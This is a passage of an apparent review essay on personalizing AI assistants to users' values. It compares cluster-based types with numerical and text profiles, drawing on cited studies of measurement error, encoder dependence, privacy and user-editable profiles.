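A system can also skip the profile and read a user's earlier choices each time it answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that this method worked best, after they had trained the decoder to use those choices. Without such training, it can fail. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten choices by a simulated user, and both models predicted further choices no better than chance. The simulated users' tastes, such as liking adverbs, were arbitrary, so the models' general knowledge of people probably helped little.

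Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that choices alone are not enough for this approach. They prove that a simplified transformer can mispredict some new users however many choices it is given. The proof depends on the simplified design, which applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. Logistic regression can recover a user's weights from enough varied comparisons, so the proof doesn't show that choices lack the necessary information.

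The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes. A quick choice suggests a strong preference and a slow one a close call. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, a model given 16 choices by people unlike those in its training data correctly predicted 63.1% of further choices. Adding response times raised this to 70.5%. Timing would be harder to interpret in a chatbot, where a slow choice may only mean that the chatbot's responses were long.

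Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, try to combine readable text with the predictive power of numbers. They train a language model to write customer profiles by rewarding text that helps predict a customer's next purchase or review. Part of the reward comes from an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The method beat other ways of writing profiles, even for kinds of products that were not in the training data. But a profile that predicts purchases does not necessarily describe the customer's values.

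### The same premises applied to profiles

Continuous profiles don't rely on the first premise, that people form distinct groups. Two users with almost the same sense of family duty get almost the same answer, even if a clustering algorithm would have put them in different groups. Profiles still rely on the other premises.

The second premise concerns sound measures. A numerical profile learned from comparisons avoids the dispute over how many moral foundations exist, but its dimensions have no fixed meaning. As Eldagla and colleagues explain, developers can transform the dimensions and the weights together without changing any prediction. For example, weights of 2 on duty and 1 on independence give the same predictions as weights of 1.5 on their sum and 0.5 on their difference. The data therefore do not settle whether a designer should name a dimension "tradition". Text profiles name values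 clearly but may name the wrong ones. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several values may explain the same ratings, and that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

Differences between cultures, instruments and occasions also affect profiles, but they cause a different kind of error. The table uses examples from earlier sections, with scores standardised to a variance of 1 and types split at the median.

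| Source of error | Effect on two types | Effect on a profile score |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four questions have higher intercepts in country B | One person in ten gets the wrong label | Everyone's score is 0.25 too high |
| Two instruments correlate at 0.65 | 27% get different labels | Scores differ by 0.67 on average |
| A retest correlates at 0.8 | 20% switch labels | Scores change by 0.50 on average |

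A typology concentrates the error on people near the boundary, while a profile spreads it over everyone. In the retest example, a system that aims its answers at the average member of each type would shift that target by 1.6 standard deviations for a fifth of users and not at all for the rest. The average shift is 0.33, less than the 0.50 for profiles, so profiles are not always steadier. They are preferable if one large error does more harm than several small ones, for example if a large error removed an argument from the answer about the father and small errors only changed the emphasis. Shrinkage would also reduce the average change in the profile from 0.50 to 0.40 in this example.

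Text profiles depend on the language model that writes or scores them. VALUEFLOW had several models rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value, and in 48% of cases the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed it. Having them rank texts instead reduced this to 29%. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions on DICES, but profiles that two smaller models wrote from the same kind of ratings did not. A company that changes its encoder could therefore change its users' profiles without any new answers from them. Sorensen and colleagues tested only profiles written in English, so it is unclear whether they work equally well for people who think about values in other terms.

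Profiles also need more evidence about each user than types do, and shrinkage only partly solves this. It avoids bad guesses about new users by treating them as average, so they may gain nothing from a profile in their first few conversations.

A profile can also expose more about a person than a cluster label does. A text profile might state outright, perhaps wrongly, that a user is religious, while membership of a cluster may only make this more likely. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own profiles, for example after an interview, and so choose what to disclose. Numerical profiles offer less protection than they seem to, because anyone who has the shared dimensions can work out which responses the user would favour.

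### Compromises between types and profiles

A designer who already has a typology could use membership probabilities instead of labels. An assistant that gives a user a 0.80 probability of belonging to one type and 0.20 to another could balance its answer accordingly. This works while the system is unsure, but as the user's record grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 even for someone who fits neither type well. The weights in PAL or VRF can represent a person as between types, and they continue to describe that person well as the record grows.

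A company could also adapt answers to individual profiles and group them only for reporting. It could sort the profiles into eight clusters, each with a short description, to check whether the assistant serves some kinds of users worse than others, and publish the results without revealing anyone's profile. Putting someone in the wrong cluster matters less here because no answer depends on the cluster. The company should still check the results with real people. When Sorensen and colleagues used profiles to simulate a population of raters, the simulation explained less than 20% of the variation in how much real raters agreed about each item.

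Letting users read and edit their profiles helps because choices alone do not show why somebody made them, and better statistics cannot solve that problem. The user with the ageing father might find that their profile puts duty to parents first and change it to say that the father's own wishes should decide. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The profile lists principles inferred from a person's judgments, and the person then decides whether to endorse them.

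Edits must also change the assistant's behaviour in the way the user expects. To test whether a profile's text matches its effect on predictions, Sorensen and colleagues showed a language model two profiles and two sets of decoder predictions and asked it to match them. In one example, the decoder gave a 92% chance that someone who puts individual liberty first would call refusing a vaccine moral, and a 94% chance that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral. The model matched 92% to 96% of cases correctly on the four large datasets but only 80% on PRISM, even though the researchers had picked the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most. Predictions therefore followed the profile text least reliably for chatbot responses, which is where an assistant would use it.

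Editing can also fail if the system keeps other information about the user. One version of Tan and colleagues' system combines the text profile with the customer's ten most recent interactions. If an assistant worked this way, the user could correct the sentence about duty to parents while earlier conversations kept pushing the answers in the old direction. To work, an edit would have to override the stored history as well as the text.
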